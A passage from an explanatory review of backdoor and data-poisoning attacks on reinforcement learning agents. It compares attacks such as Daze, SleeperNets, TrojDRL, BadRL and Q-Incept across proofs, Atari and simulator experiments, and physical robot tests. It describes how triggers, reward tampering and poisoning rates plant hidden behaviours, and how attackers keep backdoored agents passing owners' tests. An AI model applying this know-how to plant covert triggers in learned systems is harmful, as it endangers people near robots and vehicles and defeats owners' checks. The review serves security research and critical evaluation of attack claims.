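In the doctored simulator studied by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, the attacker has no access to the rewards and doesn't know what task the agent will learn. The attack, called Daze, therefore needs a penalty that works in almost any task. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator penalizes it by carrying out random actions for a while instead of the ones the agent chooses.

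Random choice can't do better on average than the best available action, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. At the road crossing, waiting is worth 6.2 points and crossing at once is worth 2.6, so a coin toss between them is worth 4.4. Even one random choice therefore lowers the robot's expected score by 1.8 points. An attacker can count on some loss of this kind without knowing how the task awards points.

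If all the actions are equally good, however, choosing at random does not reduce the agent's expected return. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues therefore assume that random action is never part of an optimal policy. Formally, they call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, following it has a higher value than taking one random action and then following it. They assume that for any policy that is not reasonable, some reasonable policy does better in every state.

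Under this assumption, they prove that any policy that is optimal in the doctored simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is optimal in the real task when no trigger is present. Like the other proofs, this one requires that triggered states never occur naturally. The guarantee is looser for continuous actions, because the proof counts any action within a set tolerance as having no error.

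Read literally, the assumption excludes more tasks than Rathbun, Lin and colleagues suggest. They describe it as fairly weak and say that it excludes only a small class of unusual tasks, but it applies to every state. Suppose the delivery robot takes a lift, and nothing it does matters until the doors open. Acting randomly in the lift is as good as doing anything else, so no policy is reasonable and the assumption fails for the whole task.

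They discuss a similar case where an agent chooses between two equally long paths. They argue that the guarantee is still likely to hold if the agent might later reach a state where acting randomly would lower its reward. This is plausible for the lift as well, since the robot could still be out of control when the doors open. But the argument is informal, and the eventual loss might be too small to affect a real learner. Their experiments included tasks that may not satisfy the assumption, and the attack still worked.

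### How far the proofs reach

All three guarantees describe optimal policies, which real training usually doesn't reach. The *SleeperNets* lemma shows that if the value of a triggered state is 0.05 below its maximum, the agent still takes the target action there 95% of the time. But a learning algorithm improves average return across all the agent's experience, and a rare situation has little effect on that average. Suppose the trigger appears on 0.05% of training steps, and one in 20 of those steps is at a busy crossing. The agent then sees the trigger at a busy crossing on only one step in 40,000, so it could ignore the trigger there every time and lose very little return.

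The proofs also don't show that a learning algorithm will reach the optimal policy. In all three altered tasks, the rewards or the outcomes of actions depend partly on the agent's current policy, so the task changes as the agent learns. Standard convergence proofs assume a fixed task, so they don't automatically apply.

The theorems also assume that a policy can choose its action in each triggered state independently of its actions in other states. A neural network has less freedom because it uses the same weights in every state. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a restriction of this kind can matter. It studies attacks without triggers in a simplified model, where rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear functions of a list of features. For example, if the reward for a single decision is a linear function of speed,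 an attacker can change the slope but cannot make medium speed earn more than both slow and fast.

For this model, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test of whether an attacker can install a chosen policy with total tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. The attacker can do this if some set of altered rewards would give the policy's actions a clear lead over every alternative in the states the policy visits, while leaving the rewards for those actions unchanged. If no such set exists, they call the task "intrinsically robust", because no attack with so little tampering can work against every standard learner. They also applied the test to linear approximations of more complex tasks and found that it separated easy targets from hard ones, although the formal guarantee doesn't extend to the original tasks.

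This is consistent with the claim that *SleeperNets* works in any task. A backdoor only has to control what the agent does in triggered states, which don't exist in the normal task, and the *SleeperNets* theory doesn't limit how differently the agent can behave in them. A large neural network is much more flexible than a straight line and may well be able to learn almost any such difference in behavior, as the backdoor theorems assume.

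The assumption that triggered states never occur naturally excludes the ordinary-looking triggers that Ashcraft and Karra studied, such as a familiar arrangement of lava squares. In several simulated tasks, Rathbun and co-authors satisfied the assumption by adding an on-off signal to the agent's observation. The signal guarantees that normal and triggered states never overlap, but it is very unlike a physical trigger such as an object in a street.

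A physical trigger can also turn one normal state into many different triggered states. For example, a sticker on a lamp post looks different at every distance and angle, and glare can hide part of it. The theorems cover only states in which the trigger is either fully present or absent. When a noisy sensor picks up only part of the trigger, the agent's behaviour depends on how its network generalises from its training examples.

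The theorems also don't measure how much harm the backdoor does. In the *SleeperNets* lemma, a triggered state has a value of 1 if the agent is certain to take the target action, whether that action is harmless or disastrous.

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes harm part of the attacker's objective. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) The attacker releases a finished policy and later activates the backdoor by slightly disturbing the system in which the policy operates. The attacker tries to maximise the return from a separate reward function rather than cause a single target action. This can simply mean minimising the victim's return. Wei and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of policy and trigger is equivalent to solving a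 two-player game with a limit on how badly the policy can perform normally. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that the solution will do much damage.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot moving around a six-by-six grid with prizes and traps. The robot normally had a 10% chance of slipping to each side when it moved, and the attacker could change this to 0% or 30%. They let the backdoored policy fall up to 20% short of the best possible normal performance. Its value was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. When they required the policy to be fully optimal without the trigger, its value with the trigger was 7.67, so the stricter requirement reduced the harm. Honest training also aims to produce a fully optimal policy, so some of the damage may come from the extra slipping itself, which could hurt a clean agent too.

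## Experiments in games and simulators

The proofs leave open how often ordinary training produces a working backdoor. Most of the experiments that address this question use games and simulators.

### Time to failure in Atari games

In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues ran what they believed were the first experiments of this kind. They attacked agents learning six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. After they altered 0.025% of the training states, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was on the screen. Clean agents almost always spread their choices over several actions.

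Kiourti and colleagues also measured how quickly the trigger could make an agent fail in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and loses a life by missing it. They picked a random moment, put the trigger into every observation from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. They made a similar count with no trigger. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

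| Breakout agent | States until a life is lost, trigger on | States until a life is lost, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored by an attacker who could change its actions in training | 24 (12) | 660 (472) |
| Backdoored by an attacker who could not | 26 (12) | 621 (463) |
| Backdoored to act at random | 20 (14) | 741 (549) |
| Clean | 723 (371) | 613 (364) |

About 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so a triggered agent usually missed one of the next few balls. A clean agent lasted about 30 times as long. The clean agent's averages with and without the trigger were close given how much individual games varied, so the damage came from the backdoor rather than from the patch hiding part of the screen.

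The agent that acted at random lost lives as quickly as the agents with a target action. In Breakout, an agent that stops following the ball will soon lose, almost regardless of what it does instead. The trigger also stayed on until the agent failed, so these figures show only that a backdoor can make an agent fail quickly under continuous triggering. A paddle that moves the wrong way for a single step can often get back in time.

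### Fewer triggers at worse moments

Cui and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do with far fewer triggers. In their attack, BadRL, the attacker uses a simulator of the game to estimate where the target action would harm the agent most. The researchers altered only 0.002% or 0.003% of training steps, about a tenth of the rate in the earlier Atari experiments, and compared the results with those of TrojDRL, the attack by Kiourti and colleagues. Each cell below gives the BadRL figure first.

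| Game | Attack success rate | States with the trigger | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 99.4% | 4.7% / 12.5% | 100% / 87.8% |
| Breakout | 100% / 26.8% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 84.9% / 3.1% |
| Qbert | 100% / 35.3% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 75.9% / 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 100% / 15.9% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 76.1% / 32.6% |

In Breakout, a trigger on about one state in 200 reduced the agent's performance to 85% below normal. This is much stronger evidence of harm than the time-to-failure test, because the agent could play normally almost all the time. But the attack assumes a more capable attacker, who has studied the task in advance and can change what the agent observes at the most damaging moments.

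In the TrojDRL results, attack success predicted harm poorly. The attack's success rate was higher in Qbert than in Space Invaders, but the agent lost 5% of its performance in Qbert and 33% in Space Invaders. Part of the difference may come from the trigger appearing four times as often in Space Invaders. Cui and colleagues also tested a variant of BadRL that reached 100% success in Pong. The agent lost 59% of its performance under this variant and all of it under the main version. They conclude that success rate alone can't measure an attack on a reinforcement learning agent, because the important measure is the reward the agent loses over the whole game.

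### Driving, trading and the *SleeperNets* comparison

Atari games are a narrow test of backdoor attacks. For *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea first repeated the earlier work on two of these games, Breakout and Qbert, and found both highly susceptible. They then added four other simulated tasks: driving round a race track, merging on a highway, steering a robot car past hazards, and trading Bitcoin.

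The SleeperNets paper compares its attack with less invasive versions of TrojDRL and BadRL. The TrojDRL version could not change the agent's actions during training, and the BadRL version used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. SleeperNets reached 100% attack success on all six tasks. The TrojDRL version ranged from 57.2% in highway merging to 99.8% in Breakout, and the BadRL version from 0.2% to 99.3% on the same two tasks. Agents with the SleeperNets backdoor also kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return on average. Because all three attacks had similar access to training, the comparison is good evidence that adaptive rewards work better than fixed ones. It is weaker evidence of how the original versions of TrojDRL and BadRL would have performed.

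Some of the averages include runs in which the attack failed. On the race track, the TrojDRL version had an average success rate of 73.0% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which is possible only if two runs were close to 100% and the third was about 19%. These agents also earned only 26.6% of a clean agent's return, so an owner who tested them would have seen that they could barely drive.

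Rathbun and colleagues measured success by recording a normal episode, adding the trigger to every observation in it, and calculating how likely the agent was to choose the target action each time. The agent did not carry out those choices, so the 100% figure covers only the situations that a well-behaved agent gets into, not those that follow a wrong action.

### When the attacker must keep rewards realistic

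In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues required every attack to keep rewards within the range that the task itself had produced. They tested the attacks on seven tasks, with five training runs for each. Their new attack, Q-Incept, also alters the record of the agent's actions. The table gives average attack success at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried for each task, which ranged from 0.1% to 10%.

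| Task | Target action | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Do nothing | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | Accelerate | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Qbert | Move right | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Cyber defence | Do nothing | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merging | Merge right | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

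In highway merging, SleeperNets had a success rate above 95% with unrestricted rewards and 0.25% of steps poisoned. When rewards were limited to realistic values, its success rate fell to 1.5%, even though the attacker could poison 10% of steps. Some of the highest success rates in the earlier papers may therefore depend on the victim's software not clipping rewards.

The cyber-defence task is CAGE Challenge 2, in which an agent protects a simulated computer network. The backdoor made the agent do nothing, which could give an attacker time to move around the network. Q-Incept achieved this on 93.2% of triggered steps, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs. When Rathbun and colleagues halved the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.5%, average success fell to 30.6%. They did not measure how much an attacker would gain from the agent's inaction.

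The researchers suggest that Breakout was the easiest task to attack because a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong time may end the game at once, and in highway merging the episode ends when the agent drives into another car. If they are right, the most reliable backdoors will often be those that do the least damage per step. Q-Incept still reached 100% in Frogger, which shows that a damaging target action makes the attack harder but not impossible.

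Poisoning more steps did not always help the older attacks. In Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 45.9% of the time when the attacker poisoned 0.1% of steps, but never at 0.3%. Q-Incept succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose, except where it had already reached 100%.

By this point, four groups of experiments had measured TrojDRL's success rate in Qbert. Kiourti and colleagues found 99% to 100%, the *SleeperNets* tests 98.4%, Cui and colleagues 35.3%, and the tests with limited rewards 22.5%. These results are compatible because the attack had different poisoning rates, powers and limits each time. Knowing only the attack and the game was therefore not enough to predict the success rate.

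### How much depends on the task

Ma and colleagues tested this sensitivity on 38 backdoors they designed for six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They varied the size of the fixed reward that TrojDRL gives for the target action. Some sizes worked well on some backdoors but failed on others, and no size worked on all of them, much as the *SleeperNets* counterexamples would suggest.

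The UNIDOOR attack adjusts the reward as training proceeds. Its tests covered 11 tasks, 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms, with each result averaged over three training runs. The UNIDOOR paper compares it with only the reward schemes from four earlier attacks, leaving out their other components, such as BadRL's optimised triggers. With one backdoor per agent, UNIDOOR's average success rate was 85.0%, while the four earlier schemes averaged between 29.8% and 73.6%.

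The success rate of TrojDRL's rewards again varied widely around the average, from less than 3% in one version of a predator-and-prey game to 99.5% with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. However, the Hopper agents scored only 0.44 on their real task, on a scale where 1 is about normal, which makes that result less impressive.

UNIDOOR's success rates varied less, from 62% to 98.5%, but the word "universal" in its title overstates the results. When each agent learned several backdoors at once, average success fell to 67.7%, and in one multi-agent game it was 4.9%. Backdoors were also harder to plant in agents that had already finished training, where single backdoors succeeded 74.5% of the time on average over the six control tasks.

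One of those tasks was Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot has to walk across rough ground. The backdoors had an average success rate of 33.3%. Ma and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean of success and normal performance for each backdoor, and these scores averaged 0.333. With normal performance at 1, the average would be 0.5 if every backdoor worked a third of the time, but 0.333 if a third of them worked perfectly and the rest not at all. For an attacker who can test the finished agent, having some backdoors that work perfectly is much better than having a trigger that usually fails.

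Ma and colleagues then measured harm by keeping the trigger on throughout each of the six control tasks.

| Task | Normal result | Result with the trigger on | Compared with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balances the pole for 495 steps | 10 to 11 steps | Worse |
| Acrobot | Finishes in 114 steps | Never finishes within 500 | About the same |
| Lunar Lander | Scores 238 | Scores −859 and always crashes or fails | Much worse |
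| MountainCar | Finishes in 127 steps | Never finishes within 10,000 | Worse |
| Pendulum | Scores −160 | Scores −1,235 to −1,370 | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | Scores 217 | Scores −112 to −117 | About the same |

The backdoor ruined the agent's performance on every task, but on half of them the agent did no worse than one that chose its actions at random. Repeating any action for long enough also hurts performance on these tasks. For example, a cart that only moves left will drop its pole with or without an attacker. The experiment shows that the attacker had firm control of the agent, but the size of the loss mostly reflects how easy each task is to fail.

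### Agents trained from fixed datasets

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied a type of offline reinforcement learning model that treats decision-making as sequence prediction. The model receives recent observations and actions, along with the return its user wants, and predicts the next action. Changing the rewards in the training data had almost no effect on the backdoor, because these models learn to copy actions rather than maximise return.

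Their attack modifies a trained model using 0.3% of the recorded trajectories. They tested it on three model designs and six tasks, which included simulated walking robots, a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen. The attack's average success rate was 71.9%, and the models kept 91.4% of their normal performance. The earlier attack *BAFFLE*, which alters 10% of the data before training, had an average success rate of 36.9%, and the models kept 79.2% of their normal performance.

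The comparison is somewhat unfair to *BAFFLE*, because Dai and colleagues scored it on how often the agent came close to one particular action, even though they class it as a policy-level attack.

Dai and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the target action. When the target set every motor to the end of its range, the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on three walking and running tasks. When the target was the middle of the range, success fell to 77.7%, 51.3% and 11.0%. One likely reason is that software usually replaces any command beyond the limit with the limit itself, so a network can overshoot an extreme target and still hit it, but it has to output a middle value accurately. Dai and colleagues note that earlier studies commonly chose extreme targets. Those studies' success rates for continuous actions may therefore overstate how often an attacker could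 succeed with a target of their choice.

They measured success on a single triggered step in each of 100 episodes. They also trained a version that repeated the target action for 5, 10 or 15 steps after the trigger appeared once, with little loss of reliability. The model can do this only while the trigger is still in its input, which covers fewer than 20 recent steps. This kind of backdoor has one target action but needs memory, so it falls somewhere between the action-level and policy-level types.

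In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured harm instead of success. They poisoned 5% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots: Walker2d, which has two legs, HalfCheetah, which runs, and Hopper. The attacked agents used cautious learning algorithms that avoid actions the dataset rarely contains. The trigger is trained to produce a damaging action that depends on the situation, so strictly the attack falls outside the definition of an action-level backdoor. The experiment is valuable because they varied how often the trigger appeared. The table shows average total reward for one of the three algorithms they tested.

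| When the trigger appears | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,430 | 4,726 | 1,941 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 4,266 | 1,930 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 3,669 | 1,377 |
| Every 10 steps | 452 | 2,873 | 33 |
| 20 steps in a row, once | 1,791 | 4,371 | 1,256 |

For Walker2d, a trigger every 20 steps reduced the reward by 8%, while a trigger every 10 steps reduced it by 87%, possibly because the robot can regain its balance if it has enough time between stumbles. HalfCheetah is much more stable, and 20 bad steps in a row reduced its reward by less than 8%.

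The trigger probably did not cause most of the damage. When Zhao and colleagues used the same trigger but poisoned records chosen at random, the Walker2d agent still earned 2,972 with the trigger on every tenth step. In the same tests, *BAFFLE* cut the Hopper agent's reward to 29 with the trigger, but that agent earned only 951 without it, compared with about 2,000 for a clean agent. An owner would probably have rejected the agent before anyone could use the backdoor.

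### Ordinary training techniques can help or hinder

The agents in most of these experiments used basic versions of standard learning algorithms. Developers often add techniques to counter plasticity loss, which is agents' tendency to lose the ability to learn late in training. *Angel or Demon* covers seven such techniques and five combinations of them. Its 14,664 cases combine nine simulated tasks, 47 backdoors and four attacks: TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR.

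The techniques made little difference to attack success when the attacker planted the backdoor during the agent's original training. The largest average change was a fall of about 9%, from layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Layer normalisation also cut the normal performance of backdoored agents by more than 30% on two tasks but barely affected clean agents, so an attacker would find such a backdoor harder to hide.

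The techniques had larger effects when the attacker modified a finished agent, and most of them weakened the backdoor in that case. Clipping the network's weights to a fixed range lowered attack success by 17% on average, but it also lowered normal performance by 20%.

Sharpness-aware minimisation had the opposite effect. It steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect on performance, and it seems to make a backdoor more stable along with everything else the agent learns. On three robotic tasks, it raised average attack success from 17.8% to 32.6%. Combinations that included it reached up to 41.8%, and one of them also raised normal performance from 0.745 to 0.915. The gain in normal performance may matter more to an attacker than the gain in attack success, because an agent that performs well is more likely to pass its owner's tests. Attacks on these finished robotic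 agents still failed more often than they succeeded in every setting.

### What a simulator leaves out

Researchers usually insert the trigger directly into the agent's observation. In CartPole, the observation is four numbers: the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. A trigger is a change to some of those numbers and doesn't correspond to any physical object.

Dai and colleagues tested imperfect triggers by adding noise that changed the trigger's values by up to 10%. Success fell from 98.0% to 77.7% for Walker2d and stayed at 100% for HalfCheetah. This suggests that a backdoor can survive some distortion, but small random errors in a list of numbers are much milder than the changes in an object's appearance as a camera moves.

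Cui and colleagues assume an attacker who can change what the deployed agent perceives at chosen moments. Such an attacker could also feed false readings to a clean agent, for example by hiding the car at a road crossing. A backdoor's advantage is that the attacker knows the response beforehand and doesn't have to work out a convincing false scene each time. The experiments mostly compare backdoors with one another, so they don't show how much that advantage is worth.

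The tasks are simple in ways that favour the attacker. A simulated agent's action generally takes effect at once, with no emergency brake, speed limit or human supervisor in between. A real vehicle might have all of these safeguards, and a backdoor in one component would have to get past them.

Most results also come from only three or five training runs per setting. An attack that fails in 20% of training runs would still succeed in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so a perfect score on one task is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. SleeperNets, however, had perfect scores on six tasks, which makes frequent failures unlikely for that attack.

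Reward is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it reflects only what the task's designer chose to score. The Lunar Lander score of −859 can't be converted into money or injuries, and a delivery robot that earns points only for speed and finished deliveries could knock someone over and lose almost no reward.

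## Experiments on physical robots

Two studies from 2026 ran backdoored reinforcement learning policies on physical robots. In the Daze study, Rathbun and colleagues trained policies in a doctored simulator and ran them on wheeled robots. They believe this was the first time a backdoor had caused harmful behaviour in real robots trained by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues, at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tested four attacks on a small robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and measured how often each worked.

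### The intersection and the waiter

The intersection task in the Daze study used two TurtleBot2 robots, small wheeled machines made for teaching and research. One ran the learned policy and had to cross a model intersection after the other had gone. The other followed a fixed program in which it stopped at the edge for a random time, then either drove straight on or turned right. The learning robot observed only the last eight images from a depth camera, which records distance instead of colour. It earned 200 points for crossing and lost 100 for a collision. The backdoor's target action was to drive both wheels forward at full speed.

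In the waiter task, a larger research robot called Fetch had to carry a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The target action combined full speed with a hard left turn.

Both policies learned in simulation, and Rathbun and colleagues also measured the backdoors' success rates of 92% to 93% there.

The researchers compared Daze with TrojDRL and SleeperNets, two older attacks that need access to the agent's rewards, after adapting both to continuous actions. The table gives average attack success over five training runs for the robot tasks and three standard simulated tasks.

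| Simulated task | Daze | TrojDRL (adapted) | SleeperNets (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
| Reacher, a jointed arm | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% |

The older attacks mostly failed on the three standard tasks. TrojDRL also reduced the agents' normal performance to 35% of a clean agent's return in HalfCheetah and 47% in Hopper. SleeperNets did much better on the robot tasks but was inconsistent. It averaged 74.5% in the waiter task with a standard deviation of 49.4 points, which suggests that it worked almost perfectly in most training runs and hardly at all in the rest.

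This comparison is weaker evidence against reward tampering than it appears. Kiourti and colleagues designed TrojDRL for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that reward attacks may need better extensions to work reliably with continuous actions. Ma and colleagues got a far higher success rate in Hopper with TrojDRL's rewards, though they used different target actions and adapted the method differently. The comparison also omits UNIDOOR, which handles continuous actions.

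All five of Daze's target actions lie at the extreme end of the range, and Dai and colleagues found such targets the easiest to hit, so a backdoor meant to make the robot drive at half speed might succeed less often. In Hopper, Daze's average success varied from 25% to 98% as Rathbun and colleagues changed two of the attack's settings. However, one combination of settings worked on all five tasks, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's task may not need to tune the attack to it.

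At the intersection, the trigger appeared on 1% of training steps, but the simulator disturbed another 2.3%. In the waiter task, the backdoored agents' average return without the trigger was 11% below that of clean agents, and it varied much more between runs. Comparison with a clean agent might raise suspicion, but an owner who has only the doctored simulator can't train one.

Daze performed better on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. It succeeded on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered steps across Qbert, Frogger, Pacman and Breakout. SleeperNets reached 100% on all four, including Frogger, where it had performed poorly when the attacker had to keep rewards realistic.

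The choice of learning algorithm mattered in some tasks. Most of the Daze experiments used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. With TD3, success rose to between 99.5% and 100% on the three standard continuous tasks. With DQN, an older algorithm for games, it fell to 74.1% in Breakout but rose to 90.1% when the trigger appeared more often in training.

### What the Daze robots did

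In the hardware tests, the intersection robot behaved properly without the trigger, waiting several seconds before crossing when the other robot paused and then turned. With the trigger object in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot normally moved slowly towards the table with the ball balanced on its plate. With the trigger in view, it turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

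Rathbun and colleagues support these demonstrations with velocities recorded during two runs of each task, with and without the trigger. At the intersection, the triggered robot accelerated forward and almost never turned. The Fetch robot accelerated forward in both conditions, but with the trigger it turned almost exclusively left. Both changes match the target action.

The velocity records and videos show that a backdoor learned in simulation can control a real robot. However, the paper reports no success rate for the physical robots, and a few demonstrations are not enough to establish one. Even if the demonstrations were a random sample, a trigger that worked only 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20.

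The records also don't include a run in which a clean policy faces the same trigger object, so it remains possible that the object would disturb any robot. That explanation is unlikely, though. The object could make a robot with a clean policy swerve or stop, but it would be a coincidence if it produced exactly the actions the attacker had chosen, full speed ahead in one task and a hard left turn in the other.

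Rathbun and colleagues also made the simulated and real settings as similar as they could. The two were nearly the same size, and flat walls surrounded both to keep background objects out of view. The real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this had little effect on the policies. A street or a restaurant would have no such walls, so the policy would have to detect the trigger among much more clutter.

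### A robot with a camera and a laser scanner

Huang and colleagues used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small two-wheeled robot that had to drive from a fixed starting point to a goal in an indoor space with stationary obstacles. Its policy combined a camera image with 36 distance readings from a laser scanner, and was trained in a simulator whose camera and scanner matched the real ones. On the physical robot, separate navigation software also used the full laser scan to avoid collisions and brake in an emergency.

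To test each backdoor, the researchers placed a printed trigger on the route in front of an obstacle and varied the direction the robot faced at the start. A trial counted as a success if the robot carried out the target behaviour (going left, going right, driving straight on or stopping). They compared their attack with three older ones, using the same network, 5% poisoning rate and variation in training images for all four. They repeated the comparison with TRPO, a learning algorithm related to PPO.

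| Policy | PPO: reached goal without trigger | PPO: attack success | TRPO: reached goal without trigger | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which had scored 100% on six simulated tasks in its original paper, came last with both PPO and TRPO. The attack by Huang and colleagues came first with both, and the backdoored robot navigated almost as well as the clean one. However, the attack failed in about one in six triggered trials with PPO and nearly one in four with TRPO.

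The description of the test procedure doesn't include the number of trials, so small differences are hard to interpret. With 100 trials per policy, chance could easily produce the two-point gap in normal navigation between the clean PPO policy and the one with the new backdoor, but would be very unlikely to produce the 26.5-point gap between the new attack and BadRL. With only 20 trials per policy, even the larger gap would be borderline significant. The similar result with TRPO makes a fluke less likely.

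The new attack also depended on all three of its main components. When Huang and colleagues removed any one of them, its success rate fell to between 43.4% and 56.7%. Altering more of the training data helped only up to a point. Doubling the poisoning rate to 10% raised attack success to 88.7% but lowered normal navigation performance to 87.3%. Raising the rate to 15% increased attack success by less than one point, to 89.4%, and lowered normal navigation performance by nearly six points, to 81.6%.

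The 83.5% success rate includes runs in which the robot stopped or turned when triggered, so it doesn't measure how often the robot collided with something. Photographs from one run show the triggered robot driving forward into a collision while the braking software was running. The software therefore didn't always prevent harm, but the main results don't measure how often it did.

### Why reliability fell

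A printed trigger changes only the camera image. The laser readings and the robot's estimate of its own movement depend on where the robot is, and they differ each time it approaches the trigger.

The policy network combines the camera and scanner readings before it chooses an action, so the robot's response to a trigger depends on both. Suppose that, in training, the robot mostly saw the trigger with open floor around it. If it later sees the trigger beside a wall, the camera part of the network may respond as before, while the scanner part favors turning away. The policy therefore has to be trained to override the scanner readings in every situation where the attacker wants to use the backdoor.

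The camera's view of the trigger also changes as the robot approaches, and the robot's safety software can alter or block an action after the policy selects it. If the policy outputs a command to drive at full speed towards an obstacle and the software brakes, the attack on the robot has failed even though the backdoor changed the policy's output.

Huang and colleagues blame all of these factors for the older attacks' poor results, but their main experiments don't separate the effects of each. For example, a test with the braking software switched off would show how many of the failures that software caused.

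Some of the shortfall may have causes other than hardware. The TurtleBot3 policy outputs continuous commands, and even in simulation the adapted version of SleeperNets succeeded on less than 8% of triggered steps in the three standard continuous tasks. The difference between its 21.3% on the robot and its 100% in earlier simulations does not measure the reality gap, because the tasks, action types and definitions of success also differ.

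To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to run the same policy on the same trials in simulation and on the real robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) does this for a boat that learned to collect floating waste and has no backdoor. It tests 15 goals under each of 14 conditions, with 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water. Under two conditions that severely disturbed the motor commands, the boat missed goals both in simulation and on the water. Under the other 12, it missed only one goal, on the water.

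The boat's ordinary skills thus transferred to the real world with little loss. A backdoor might not transfer as well, since the developer works to make the normal task transfer and has no reason to do the same for the trigger. Neither robot study provides the numbers to check this. The Daze study reports success rates only from simulation, and the main results of Huang and colleagues include them only from hardware.

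### Later tests on robot arms

The clearest trial counts come from robots that learned by copying human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on sorting screws by colour and collecting items from a table. The backdoor made the arm drop an object while lifting it. The researchers ran ten trials for every combination of arm and task, both with and without the trigger.

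| Arm and task | Normal task completed | Backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, collecting | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The backdoor worked in 36 of 40 trials, though ten trials per condition is a small sample. The attack needed only five altered demonstrations, but these made up a tenth of the training set, a far larger share than in most reinforcement learning attacks.

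Dropping an object takes a sequence of movements, so this backdoor is not strictly action-level. The two kinds of training differ in how the backdoor gets into the network, but the experiment is still relevant to reinforcement learning agents because both networks have to recognise a physical trigger in a real camera image and turn it into movement.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a backdoor on another arm, one that follows written instructions. In 80 trials with the trigger, the arm failed at its instructed task in 72 and completed the attacker's chosen task in 46. Making the arm fail was much easier than directing it, so the attack's success rate depends heavily on which of the two counts as success. The arm was not very reliable even without the trigger, completing only 48 of 80 trials.

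Other recent work has not tested backdoors in reinforcement learning agents on physical robots. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and can replace a simulator. They tested the resulting agents only in simulation, and say the attack's effectiveness in more realistic robot training remains unverified.

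### From small robots to larger machines

The robot experiments took place indoors with small machines, mostly at low speed. That affects reliability and harm differently.

A physical trigger probably works more reliably on a slow robot. Suppose a robot can recognise a trigger from two metres away. At half a metre per second, it takes four seconds to reach the trigger, and the policy can choose the target action many times. A car at 50 km/h covers the same two metres in 0.14 seconds. A car's camera can see further than that, but rain, glare, shadows and other traffic can make the trigger harder to recognise. Many automated cars also combine several sensors, and an outsider with a physical trigger may be able to influence only some of them.

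Experiments on small robots are almost no guide to how much damage a backdoor could cause in a larger vehicle. A 4 kg robot moving at half a metre per second has a kinetic energy of half a joule, while a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules. The robot can also recover from most mistakes by stopping, whereas a car that accelerates at the wrong moment may hit something before any safety system can react. A trigger could therefore be more dangerous in a car even if it worked less reliably there.

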